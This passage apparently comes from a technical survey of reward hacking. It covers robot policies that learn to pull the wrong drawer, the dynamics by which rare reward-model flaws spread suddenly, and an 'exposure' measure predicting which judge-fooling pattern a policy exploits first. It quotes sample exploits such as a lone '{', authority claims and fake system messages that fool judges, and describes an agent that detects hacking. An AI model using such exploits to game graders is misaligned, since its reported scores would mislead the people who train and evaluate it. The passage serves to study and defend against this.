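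The simulator recorded how far each drawer moved, which gave the researchers a gold measure that was unavailable to both the policy and Robometer. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A "wrong-object failure" was an unsuccessful attempt that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Most other unsuccessful attempts made little progress.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, but it barely separated successes from wrong-object failures. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.850 across all failures and 0.539 for wrong-object failures alone, where 0.5 is chance.

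The overall figure is an exact weighted average:

AUROC against all failures = λ · (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC against other failures).

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy failed 424 of its 512 attempts, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong object, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the others, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Robometer scored well mostly because it recognised attempts in which little had happened.

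Wrong-object failures made up 14.1% of the starting policy's attempts, so this flaw was not dormant. A dormant flaw would be much harder to detect. If only 1 in 10,000 failures had involved the wrong object, Robometer could have ranked every one of them above every success, and its overall AUROC would have fallen by less than 0.0001.

Luo and colleagues then trained the policy against Robometer in five runs. On average, success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points. Both rose in every run. In five more runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-object failures changed by 1.6 points, within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced much the same pattern as Robometer. Developers who tracked only the success rate would have seen a steadily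 improving policy.

### Which outcomes training amplifies

The explanation extends the rule that Shapira and colleagues found for sycophancy. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher, on average, than the attempts it can replace. Pulling out the upper drawer could replace any kind of attempt, so in that task it becomes more common when it scores above the average for all attempts.

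That average was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so both could become much more common by replacing low-scoring failures, even though successes scored slightly higher. The researchers saw this replacement directly when they trained a second starting policy and compared attempts from the same random seeds before and after training. Across five runs, 302 of the other failures had turned into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures.

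Strong optimisation favours whichever outcome has the very highest scores. In a restricted version of the task, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each of which steered the robot differently. In one GRPO run against Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so the success rate would have revealed the problem here.

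In a stacking task, the researchers could make predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there.

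- With a near-red decoy in the second position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69%. Training on true success eliminated them.
- With the two cubes swapped, the target had the advantage. The researchers predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.
- With the target back in the first position and training split between near-red and blue decoys, Robometer's preferences favoured the target's position overall. The researchers again predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

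The reward model and the starting policy were the same in all three arrangements. Whether the error did harm depended on which outcomes it ranked in the wrong order, and an accuracy figure does not show this.

Luo and colleagues applied the rule to nine full training studies, and it gave the right direction in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. Applying the rule takes 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for a training run. But someone must first think of the failure and label examples of it, and the starting policy must produce some. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in 512 attempts.

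### Repairing the reward

To find out what Robometer was rewarding, the researchers scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the upper drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer still scored higher than videos of it opening the upper one. Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task, but not which drawer the instruction named.

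The repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object the instruction does not name back where it started, re-renders the eight frames and passes them to the same Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks like one that achieved nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The rule therefore implied that wrong-object failures would no longer grow.

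Training confirmed this on both tasks. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, three runs with the repaired reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved, failed on the drawer task because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

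Luo and colleagues also ran the simulation-trained drawer policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for the starting policy and for each reward:

| Reward used in training | Change in success, simulation | Change in wrong-object failures, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong-object failures, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
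| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with objects put back | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training against Robometer almost tripled wrong-object failures on the real robot, while training against the repaired reward kept them close to the starting rate. The gap between the Robometer and completion policies was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the gap's direction is more certain than its size.

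The repair needs a simulator that can move objects back, but no labelled outcomes or retraining of the reward model. It removes only the error that the researchers had already diagnosed.

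## Why does a flaw go unexploited at first and then spread suddenly?

The robot's drawer error could spread from the first update because the starting policy already pulled out the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts. An error on a much rarer output may have no visible effect for most of a run, and then that output may come to dominate within a small fraction of the run. This happens because policy gradient changes an output's probability at a rate that depends on that probability, so the probability of a rare output grows slowly until the output is no longer rare.

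### What moves an output's probability

A policy gives each possible output a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Raising one logit by 1 makes that output about 2.7 times as probable relative to every other output.

In the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues analysed, each complete output y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), its features. Its logit is the inner product of those features with the policy's adjustable parameters. Under policy gradient, the logit of y changes at the rate

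π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all other outputs z. Here π(y) is the current probability of y, A(y) is its advantage (its proxy reward minus the policy's current average), and ‖φ(y)‖ is the length of its feature list. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar two outputs are.

The first term is the output's effect on itself. With features of length 1, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an advantage of 1 raises its own logit at a rate of 0.0001. An output with a probability of one half and an advantage of 0.1 raises its own logit at a rate of 0.05, which is 500 times as fast. The sum is the effect of every other output, and it can be large even when y is extremely rare.

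The model has a single prompt, a finite set of outputs and fixed features, while a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt and learns new features as it trains. The model's exact gradients weight every possible output by its probability, whereas real training uses only a sample of outputs.

### A flaw with one competitor

Suppose a policy has only two possible outputs, with unrelated features of length 1. The flawed output has probability p and scores 1, and the other scores 0. The average reward is then p, so the flawed output's advantage is 1 − p and the other's is −p. The flawed output's logit rises at the rate p(1 − p), the other's falls at the same rate, and the gap between them widens at 2p(1 − p). Under softmax, p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate at which the gap widens, which gives

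dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

While p is small, growth is roughly 2p², so a flaw ten times rarer grows a hundred times more slowly. Solving the equation gives the time to go from a starting probability p₀ to one half:

t = ½ · [ 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) ].

For a rare flaw this is close to 1/(2p₀). The unit of time is arbitrary, since it depends on the learning rate.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 1% | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
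|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 47 | 54 | 61 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 452 | 500 | 506 | 513 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,955 | 5,002 | 5,009 | 5,015 |

A flaw that starts at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 is still near 0.2% halfway through the time it takes to reach 50%, and near 1.1% after nine tenths of that time. It then goes from 10% to 90% in 13 units of time. The reward model and training method don't change at that point. The growth rate has been rising from the start, but the early growth is too small to see on a plot of the policy's behaviour. It would be visible on a plot of 1/p, where p is the flaw's frequency, because 1/p falls steadily by about 2 per unit of time while the flaw is rare. Drawing that plot requires enough samples to measure p and knowing in advance which output to count.

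Slow starts like this are a general property of softmax policies and affect good outputs as well as flawed ones. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that training can be extremely slow even when every gradient is exact.

### Competition from good answers

In the example, the flawed output has little competition because the only alternative scores 0. Suppose instead that the flawed output starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 and scores 1, a good answer starts at 50% and scores 0.8, and the remaining probability is spread over thousands of unrelated wrong answers that score 0. The average reward is about 0.4. The good answer's logit rises at about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the flawed output's at about 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006, so the good answer's logit rises more than 300 times as fast despite its lower score.

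Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the flawed output becomes less likely as the policy learns the good answer, even though the flawed output still has the highest score. By the time the good answer reaches 99%, the flawed output is about fifty times rarer, at roughly 1 in 50,000. Its advantage has also shrunk, from 0.6 to 0.2, because the average reward has risen to about 0.8.

Shang and colleagues prove a strong version of this effect. They consider a common output with a mediocre reward and a rare one with the highest reward. If the mediocre output starts with at least 80% of the probability and a few other conditions hold, the top-scoring output becomes steadily less probable until the policy almost always produces the mediocre one. The policy then takes a very long time to move away from it, and this delay grows without limit as the top-scoring output's starting probability approaches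 zero. In their theorem the top-scoring output is the best answer, so the delay is a problem. But the dynamics depend only on the reward that training maximises, so a flawed output with the highest proxy reward would be delayed in the same way.

This protection depends on the policy having a good answer to learn. On prompts it almost never solves, good answers compete only weakly with outputs that exploit the flaw, so the case is closer to the two-output example.

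### How long the guarantee lasts

The theorem on improbable outputs guarantees, for a limited time, that training on the proxy reward gives nearly the same policy as training on the gold reward. Let p₀ be the total starting probability of the outputs on which the two rewards disagree, Δ the largest disagreement, and B the length of the longest feature list. Let ε be the permitted difference between the two policies, measured by total variation distance: the most that the policies can differ in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Rearranging the theorem's condition gives the guaranteed period:

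T = (1 / 10B²) · ln( 2ε / (Δ · p₀) ).

The guaranteed time grows only with the logarithm of the flaw's rarity. With B = 1, making the flaw ten times rarer adds ln(10)/10, or about 0.23 units of time, whether its initial probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

In the two-output example, suppose the gold reward for both outputs is 0, so training on it would leave the policy unchanged. The theorem guarantees that the difference stays within 1 percentage point for 0.30 units of time if the flaw starts at 1 in 1,000, and for 0.53 units if it starts at 1 in 10,000. The flaw actually takes about 457 and 4,955 units, respectively, to gain that percentage point. The guaranteed time is therefore far shorter than the actual time here, and the end of the guarantee doesn't indicate that the flaw is about to spread.

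The gap arises because the proof has to cover every possible arrangement of features, including ones in which other outputs push the flaw's probability up. No logit can move faster than 2B² per unit of time, so the flawed outputs' total probability grows by a factor of at most e^(4B²) per unit. Growth at a constant exponential rate would take a flaw from any starting probability to a fixed share in a time proportional to the logarithm of its rarity. In the two-output example, the flaw's probability rises only through the flawed output itself, at a rate limited by that same probability, so the wait is proportional to the flaw's rarity.

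### How related outputs can help a flaw

Suppose a policy has two common outputs. One scores 1 and starts with a probability of 20%, and the other scores 0. A third, flawed output is too rare to affect either. Each output has a feature vector of length 1. The flawed output's vector has an inner product of s with the rewarded output's vector and 0 with the other's.

As training raises the rewarded output from 20% to 80%, which takes 6.5 units of time, the flaw's probability grows by a factor of 4^s. It doubles if s = 0.5 and quadruples if s = 1, because the two outputs then have the same features and grow by the same factor. In the two-output example, a flaw starting at 1 in 10,000 would need about 3,750 units to quadruple by itself. The flaw's own score contributes almost nothing to this growth, which can happen even if the policy has never sampled the flaw. If s were negative, the same process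 would make the flaw rarer.

A real policy might therefore drift towards a flaw while learning something useful. For instance, rewarding short final answers could make it more likely to answer with a bare symbol that the judge happens to accept. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) lists "correctness-to-hack leakage" among the causes of growth in wrongly accepted responses. The phrase suggests a similar spillover from correct answers to exploits.

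*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides some experimental evidence consistent with this. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO in eight runs, each with a bonus added to the judge's score for one arbitrary feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy came to exploit the bonus in six runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

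The researchers looked back at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and calculated how strongly each feature went together with success on the real task. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 when successful outputs show the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. On both of the datasets they used, the onset came in the order of the odds ratios:

| Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
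|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | 0.57 | 460 |

One explanation is that reinforcing successful answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. Six runs are too few to establish this, and the features may also have differed in how common they were at the start. The researchers suspect that rarity explains the two runs without exploitation.

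In five of the six runs, the exploit's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the run with a bonus for a rigid output format. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. How fast a flaw spreads may therefore depend on how reliably the policy can produce the exploit, as well as on how often it tries.

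A chain of related outputs can lead a policy to something it would almost never have produced at the start. The agent that overwhelmed the Gaia2 judge with code got there by producing increasingly complex strings. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed the equivalent process for correct answers in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. In their model, progress on easier problems makes slightly harder ones learnable. Progress is steady if the problems range smoothly from easy to hard, but if there are large gaps in difficulty, reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps. They saw both patterns when training models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

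Larger language models show such jumps too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long stretches with little reward followed by abrupt success in models of 4 and 14 billion parameters learning to write programs. These models were learning correct solutions, but the training algorithm receives only a score, so a wrongly rewarded output could also stay rare for a long time and then spread suddenly.

### Sampling adds chance

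With exact gradients, every output has some effect on every update. In a real run, an output that the policy never samples has no direct effect at all. Each of the main runs by Lyu and colleagues drew 76,800 samples: 300 steps, 32 prompts per step and 8 samples per prompt. If an output's probability stays at 1 in 100,000, the chance that it never appears in such a run is

(1 − 1/100,000)^76,800 ≈ 46%.

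If a training run draws about 76,000 samples, an output with a 1 in a million chance of appearing in each sample has about a 93% chance of never appearing. At 1 in 10,000, that chance is only 0.05%. Two runs with the same reward model and the same starting policy can therefore end differently if only one of them happens to sample a flaw. Even then, the policy may not learn to exploit the flaw, since one update may be too small to make the output appear again soon.

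In an experiment on rewards for correct answers, Shang and colleagues found that chance strongly affected what a model learned. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two extra instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When they rewarded only answers that followed both, and the model rarely did so at first, it learned both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Results varied even with a fixed random seed, because small differences in how the graphics processors did the calculations could change the result.

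GRPO also departs from the simple model by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one output in a group of eight scores 1 and the others score 0, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with just under 1 in the two-output example. This shortens the wait by a similar factor while the flaw is rare. If groups were so large that nearly all of them contained the flaw, the wait for it to spread from 1 in 1,000 outputs to half of them would fall from 506 units to about 32. At the start, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain the flaw. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives GRPO's behaviour under a KL penalty, and there too the weight on a rewarded output depends on the policy's current success rate.

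The two-output times therefore don't predict the timing in a real run. *SimHack* (2026) finds that the onset of reward hacking depends on the training settings and chance as well as on its initial frequency. Frequency still matters a great deal. Lyu and colleagues found that onset came earlier as exposure rose, roughly in inverse proportion.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use their analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on gold reward during training:

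| Error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Training can reach the bad output | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| A bad output gets a middling score | It starts out more probable than the best output | Harmful: can delay learning the best output |
| An output gets a wrong score below the policy's starting average | It is not the best output | Usually benign |
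| An output gets any wrong score | It is very improbable at the start | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre output gets a low score | It starts out more probable than the best output | Beneficial: can keep the policy from settling on it |

An error's category depends on the policy and how long it is trained, so a dormant flaw can fit both the first row and the fourth. The category can also depend on how similar the outputs are. If the mediocre output closely resembles the best one, a low score for the mediocre one makes both less likely and can keep the policy from ever settling on the best output.

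The researchers based a test on the third row. Their harm-aware version of accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected output still scores below the policy's average for that prompt, which they estimate from ten samples. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, with another reward model supplying the gold reward, and checked whether accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward. The rank correlations below are from their published results. The last column shows how gold reward changed under one of the 13, an InternLM2 reward model.

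| Policy | Correlation, plain accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Change in gold reward with InternLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | −1.95 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.97 |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for two policies and made almost no difference for the other two. Even the best correlation was weak.

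The InternLM2 reward model correctly ranked 82.8% of the pairs, which were the same for all four policies. Training against it improved the OLMo policy more than training against any of the other 12 reward models did, but it ruined two of the other policies. After this training, the smaller Llama policy won fewer than 1% of comparisons with its own starting version, according to a GPT judge. Harm-aware accuracy did not distinguish the InternLM2 model from a reward model that improved the smaller Llama policy, since both scored 85.0% for that policy. The paper does not trace what the two ruined policies learned to exploit, so these failures may or may not involve dormant flaws.

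Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by how probable its outputs were under the starting policy, since errors on improbable outputs should matter less. This did not consistently improve the predictions. It would be counterproductive for finding dormant flaws, because it gives the least weight to the outputs where those flaws occur.

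## Which flaw does a policy exploit first?

A judge can have many flaws, but a policy usually starts by exploiting one. Tests of the judge show how easily each pattern fools it, but not how often the policy will try it. Lyu and colleagues measured both before training and multiplied them. The product identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone did so in 6.

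### Exposure

A pattern's propensity is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show it. Its false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it when it deserves no reward. Their product is the pattern's exposure:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate.

Exposure multiplied by the number of outputs sampled per training step is the expected number of wrongly rewarded outputs per step at the start of training. All exposure figures below are this expected number, calculated for 256 outputs per step.

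In one run, the starting policy claimed authority instead of solving the problem in 2.13% of its outputs, with lines such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The judge accepted this line on 61% of problems, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The judge accepted a second pattern, asserting that a proof exists without giving one, on 90% of problems, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of outputs, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 60 and never exploited the second.

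### Planting the patterns

The policy had 1.5 billion parameters. The problems had whole-number answers, so a hidden rule could supply the gold reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) supplied 13 of the 14 patterns. For each of seven judges, a pattern's false-positive rate was the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted a fixed example of the pattern. Lyu and colleagues tested single strings because training reinforces particular strings, whose rates can differ from the pattern's average by up to 67 percentage points.

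The untrained policy produced these patterns so rarely that their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of those answers with pattern strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern received each dose once. This changed the policy's propensities but not a judge's false-positive rates, so the researchers could separate the two factors.

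They then sampled each version 4,000 times on hard problems and 4,000 times on easy ones to measure propensities, and recorded every exposure before training. The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 runs with four judges, on hard and easy problems, from each of the three versions;
- 9 runs with three further judges, on hard problems only;
- 3 runs on hard problems without planted patterns.

Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. Onset was the first of two consecutive checks at which the rate of wrong but accepted answers of one pattern was at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start.

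Exploitation began in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, and in no other runs. The table compares what each measure would have predicted. The AUROC, calculated across the first 24 runs, is the chance that a measure ranks a pattern the policy exploited above one it did not exploit.

| Measure taken before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
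| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate has a high AUROC partly because many patterns almost never fool a given judge, so they are easy to rule out. It is much worse at distinguishing among the patterns that do fool the judge. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

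An AUROC below 0.5 means that the policy tended to exploit less accurate judges less often. For example, it exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three hard runs, but exploited the model that judge was fine-tuned from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. Fine-tuning made the judge better at grading ordinary answers but worse at rejecting a lone "{", which it accepted on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

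These 12 results are not fully independent, because the runs started from only three fine-tuned versions of the policy. The evidence that propensity itself causes exploitation is also weaker than the evidence from the predictions. In the first 24 runs, seven onsets came from patterns at the highest dose, two from patterns at the middle dose and none from patterns at the lowest (p = 0.056 for a dose effect).

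Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. With x for exposure, the fitted onset step is

t ≈ 281 / x^1.03,

so doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halves the wait, much as the two-output example implies for a rare flaw. One explanation is that onset takes a roughly fixed number of rewards, and the pattern with the highest exposure collects them fastest. The number was only roughly fixed, since patterns collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset.

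### Two patterns at a time

In the main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find in real data. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would favour one pattern while either the false-positive rate or the propensity favoured the other.

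| Pattern with higher exposure (propensity × false-positive rate) | Other pattern | Exposures | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (2.13% × 61%) | Unproved assertion (0.59% × 90%) | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Claim of authority (2.16% × 61%) | Unproved assertion (0.39% × 90%) | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| "{" (2.46% × 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.66% × 86%) | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
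| "{" (2.58% × 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.56% × 86%) | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Unproved assertion (1.40% × 90%) | Fake system message (1.87% × 30%) | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Unproved assertion (1.59% × 90%) | Fake system message (2.02% × 30%) | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

The policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure in all six runs, and every onset fell inside its window. Predictions based on the false-positive rate would have been wrong in the first four runs, and predictions based on propensity would have been wrong in the last two. Onsets always came earlier than the timing formula predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

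The researchers deliberately chose clear cases, training a version only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest and was itself at least 2.5. They dropped one planned pair because its measured propensities left the prediction too uncertain. The results therefore provide little evidence about patterns with nearly equal exposure.

### Why exploitation began only on hard problems

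In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the policy exploited the reward model on the hard problems but not the easy ones. No pair showed the reverse. Low exposure does not explain the difference, because some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on easy problems and still did not spread.

Part of the answer is how GRPO turns scores into advantages. Suppose the judge gives each output 1 or 0 and accepts a share q of a group of eight. The mean score is q and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so each accepted output has the advantage

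(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

In the first 10 steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of outputs on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted output has an advantage of 1.8 when the acceptance rate q is 0.21, and 0.7 when q is 0.64. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised GRPO's division by the standard deviation for giving questions of different difficulty unequal weight. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a question that the policy solves with probability p gets weight 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = ½ and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. But dropping the division would leave most of the gap between hard and easy problems, because subtracting the mean alone makes an accepted exploit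 worth 0.79 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones, a ratio of 2.2.

The judge also rejects some attempts at an exploit, and each rejection makes the pattern less probable. On average, trying a pattern has an advantage proportional to

(false-positive rate − q) / √( q(1 − q) ).

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this expression is about +0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones, so the pattern raises the reward only on hard problems, like the brace in the earlier example. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the expression by propensity to get a second score. This score also identified the first pattern exploited in every main and two-pattern run, and its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

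Difficulty may be only part of the explanation, because the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources. Difficulty could also raise the propensity to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five AI models tested on games such as Wordle cheated more often at harder levels, without any reinforcement learning. The exposures measured in Lyu and colleagues' runs already include any difference in propensity.

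### Patches and later takeovers

A developer who finds a flaw may block it with a rule. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs while automatically rejecting one pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run.

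Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, propensity did so in two, and the false-positive rate did so in none. In the run it got wrong, exposure predicted a fake system message, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. The judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's outputs in that run, so the message added little reward. The policy first exploited the claim of authority instead, which ranked only third by exposure.

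Exposure describes the starting policy, so it is less informative about what happens after the first exploit has spread. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern later took over, with onsets 10, 20 and 130 steps after that of the first. These later patterns had starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than that of any pattern the policy exploited in the main runs.

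The later patterns could still take over because they had higher false-positive rates. Suppose the policy answers "{" almost every time, and the judge accepts it on 69% of problems. The average reward is then about 0.69, so "{" no longer has an advantage over the average, but "Thought process:", which the judge accepts on 86% of problems, does. In all six runs with a second onset, including two main runs and one with a blocked pattern, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. But a takeover also requires the policy to keep producing that pattern. In one of the two-pattern runs, the unproved assertion had the higher false-positive rate but disappeared from the outputs, and the claim of authority was not displaced.

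### Biases that can accompany a good answer

The patterns in these experiments replace the answer; for example, an output that is only a brace cannot also solve the problem. Other flaws reward something a policy can add to a good answer, such as a flattering remark about its own work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested such flaws in eight runs with planted bonuses, using a training environment called CHERRL.

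CHERRL uses two judges. One scores the output against a rubric, and the other looks for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

rubric score + α · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0),

with α = 0.5 in the main runs. The rubric score alone serves as the gold reward. The four features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The researchers tested each on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions.

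Onset required two measures to pass their thresholds at the same time: the gap between total reward and rubric score, and the share of top-scoring outputs that showed the feature. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common onset step. For self-praise on instruction-following tasks, the 12 results ranged from step 478 to step 492. For the rigid format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443, so its onset was much less definite.

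The researchers separate a bias's discoverability, or how soon exploitation begins, from its exploitability, or how quickly it grows afterwards. They link discoverability to the odds ratios described earlier, and exploitability to how reliably the policy can produce the feature when asked. They tested both ideas further by varying α in two of the runs:

| Feature and task | α | Onset (step) | Growth after onset | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Odds ratio, first 30 steps |
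|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid format, instructions | 0.3 | 316 | 20% to 30% in 140 steps | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Rigid format, instructions | 0.5 | 301 | 20% to 30% in 140 steps | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Rigid format, instructions | 1.0 | 262 | 20% to 30% in 143 steps | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Particular words, medical | 0.3 | 133 | 20% to 60% in 29 steps | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Particular words, medical | 0.5 | 91 | 20% to 60% in 18 steps | 0.91 | 0.78 |
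| Particular words, medical | 1.0 | 70 | 20% to 60% in 20 steps | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The growth results fit the account of exploitability. Particular words, which the policy could always produce, spread much faster than the rigid format, which it often failed to produce even when asked. The format spread slowly whatever the size of the bonus.

The evidence on discoverability is weaker. The paper reports that features with lower odds ratios took longer to discover at every value of α, but the table contradicts this. The rigid format always had the later onset, yet it had the lower odds ratio in only one of the six comparisons, at α = 0.5 over the first 60 steps. These comparisons mix two kinds of task, so they do not overturn the ordering within each task in the main runs, but they do make the odds ratio look unreliable as a predictor.

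Exposure might predict these onsets better. The second judge is supposed to reward the feature whenever it appears, so differences in exposure would come mostly from how often the starting policy produces it. The paper does not report those frequencies, but the researchers do cite the feature's rarity to explain why two runs showed no exploitation. Those runs rewarded warm closings in instruction-following tasks and rigid formats in medical answers.

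### Finding the onset in training logs

CHERRL records when exploitation began, which also makes it possible to test whether an AI agent can find the onset afterwards. CHERRL's Reward Hacking Detection Agent reads the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores from a finished run. It is not given the separate rubric score or told which bias the researchers planted.

The agent samples outputs from the whole run and looks for a habit that is common late in training but rare early on. It then measures how often the habit appears at intermediate steps, narrows the search to the steps where it becomes more common, and checks that it persists in high-scoring outputs. In one run, the agent found that the policy was filling its answers with variants of "empower".

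Across the six runs with exploitation, the better version of the agent dated the onset an average of 20 steps away from the reference. Most of the error came from the rigid format, which it dated to step 383 instead of 301. Step 383 is still within the range given by the different thresholds. The same language model inside a general coding agent was off by an average of 33 steps. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps, found nothing in three of the six runs. Giving it the total scores did not help.

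The agent cost about five cents per run. The reported test covers only runs with exploitation, so it does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on runs without it. The agent also had the whole log, including the period when the habit was obvious. Its descriptions of the bias were sometimes vague or wrong even when the timing was close. One version dated the bias in the medical self-praise run to within a step but called it a format template.

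### How far the predictions reach

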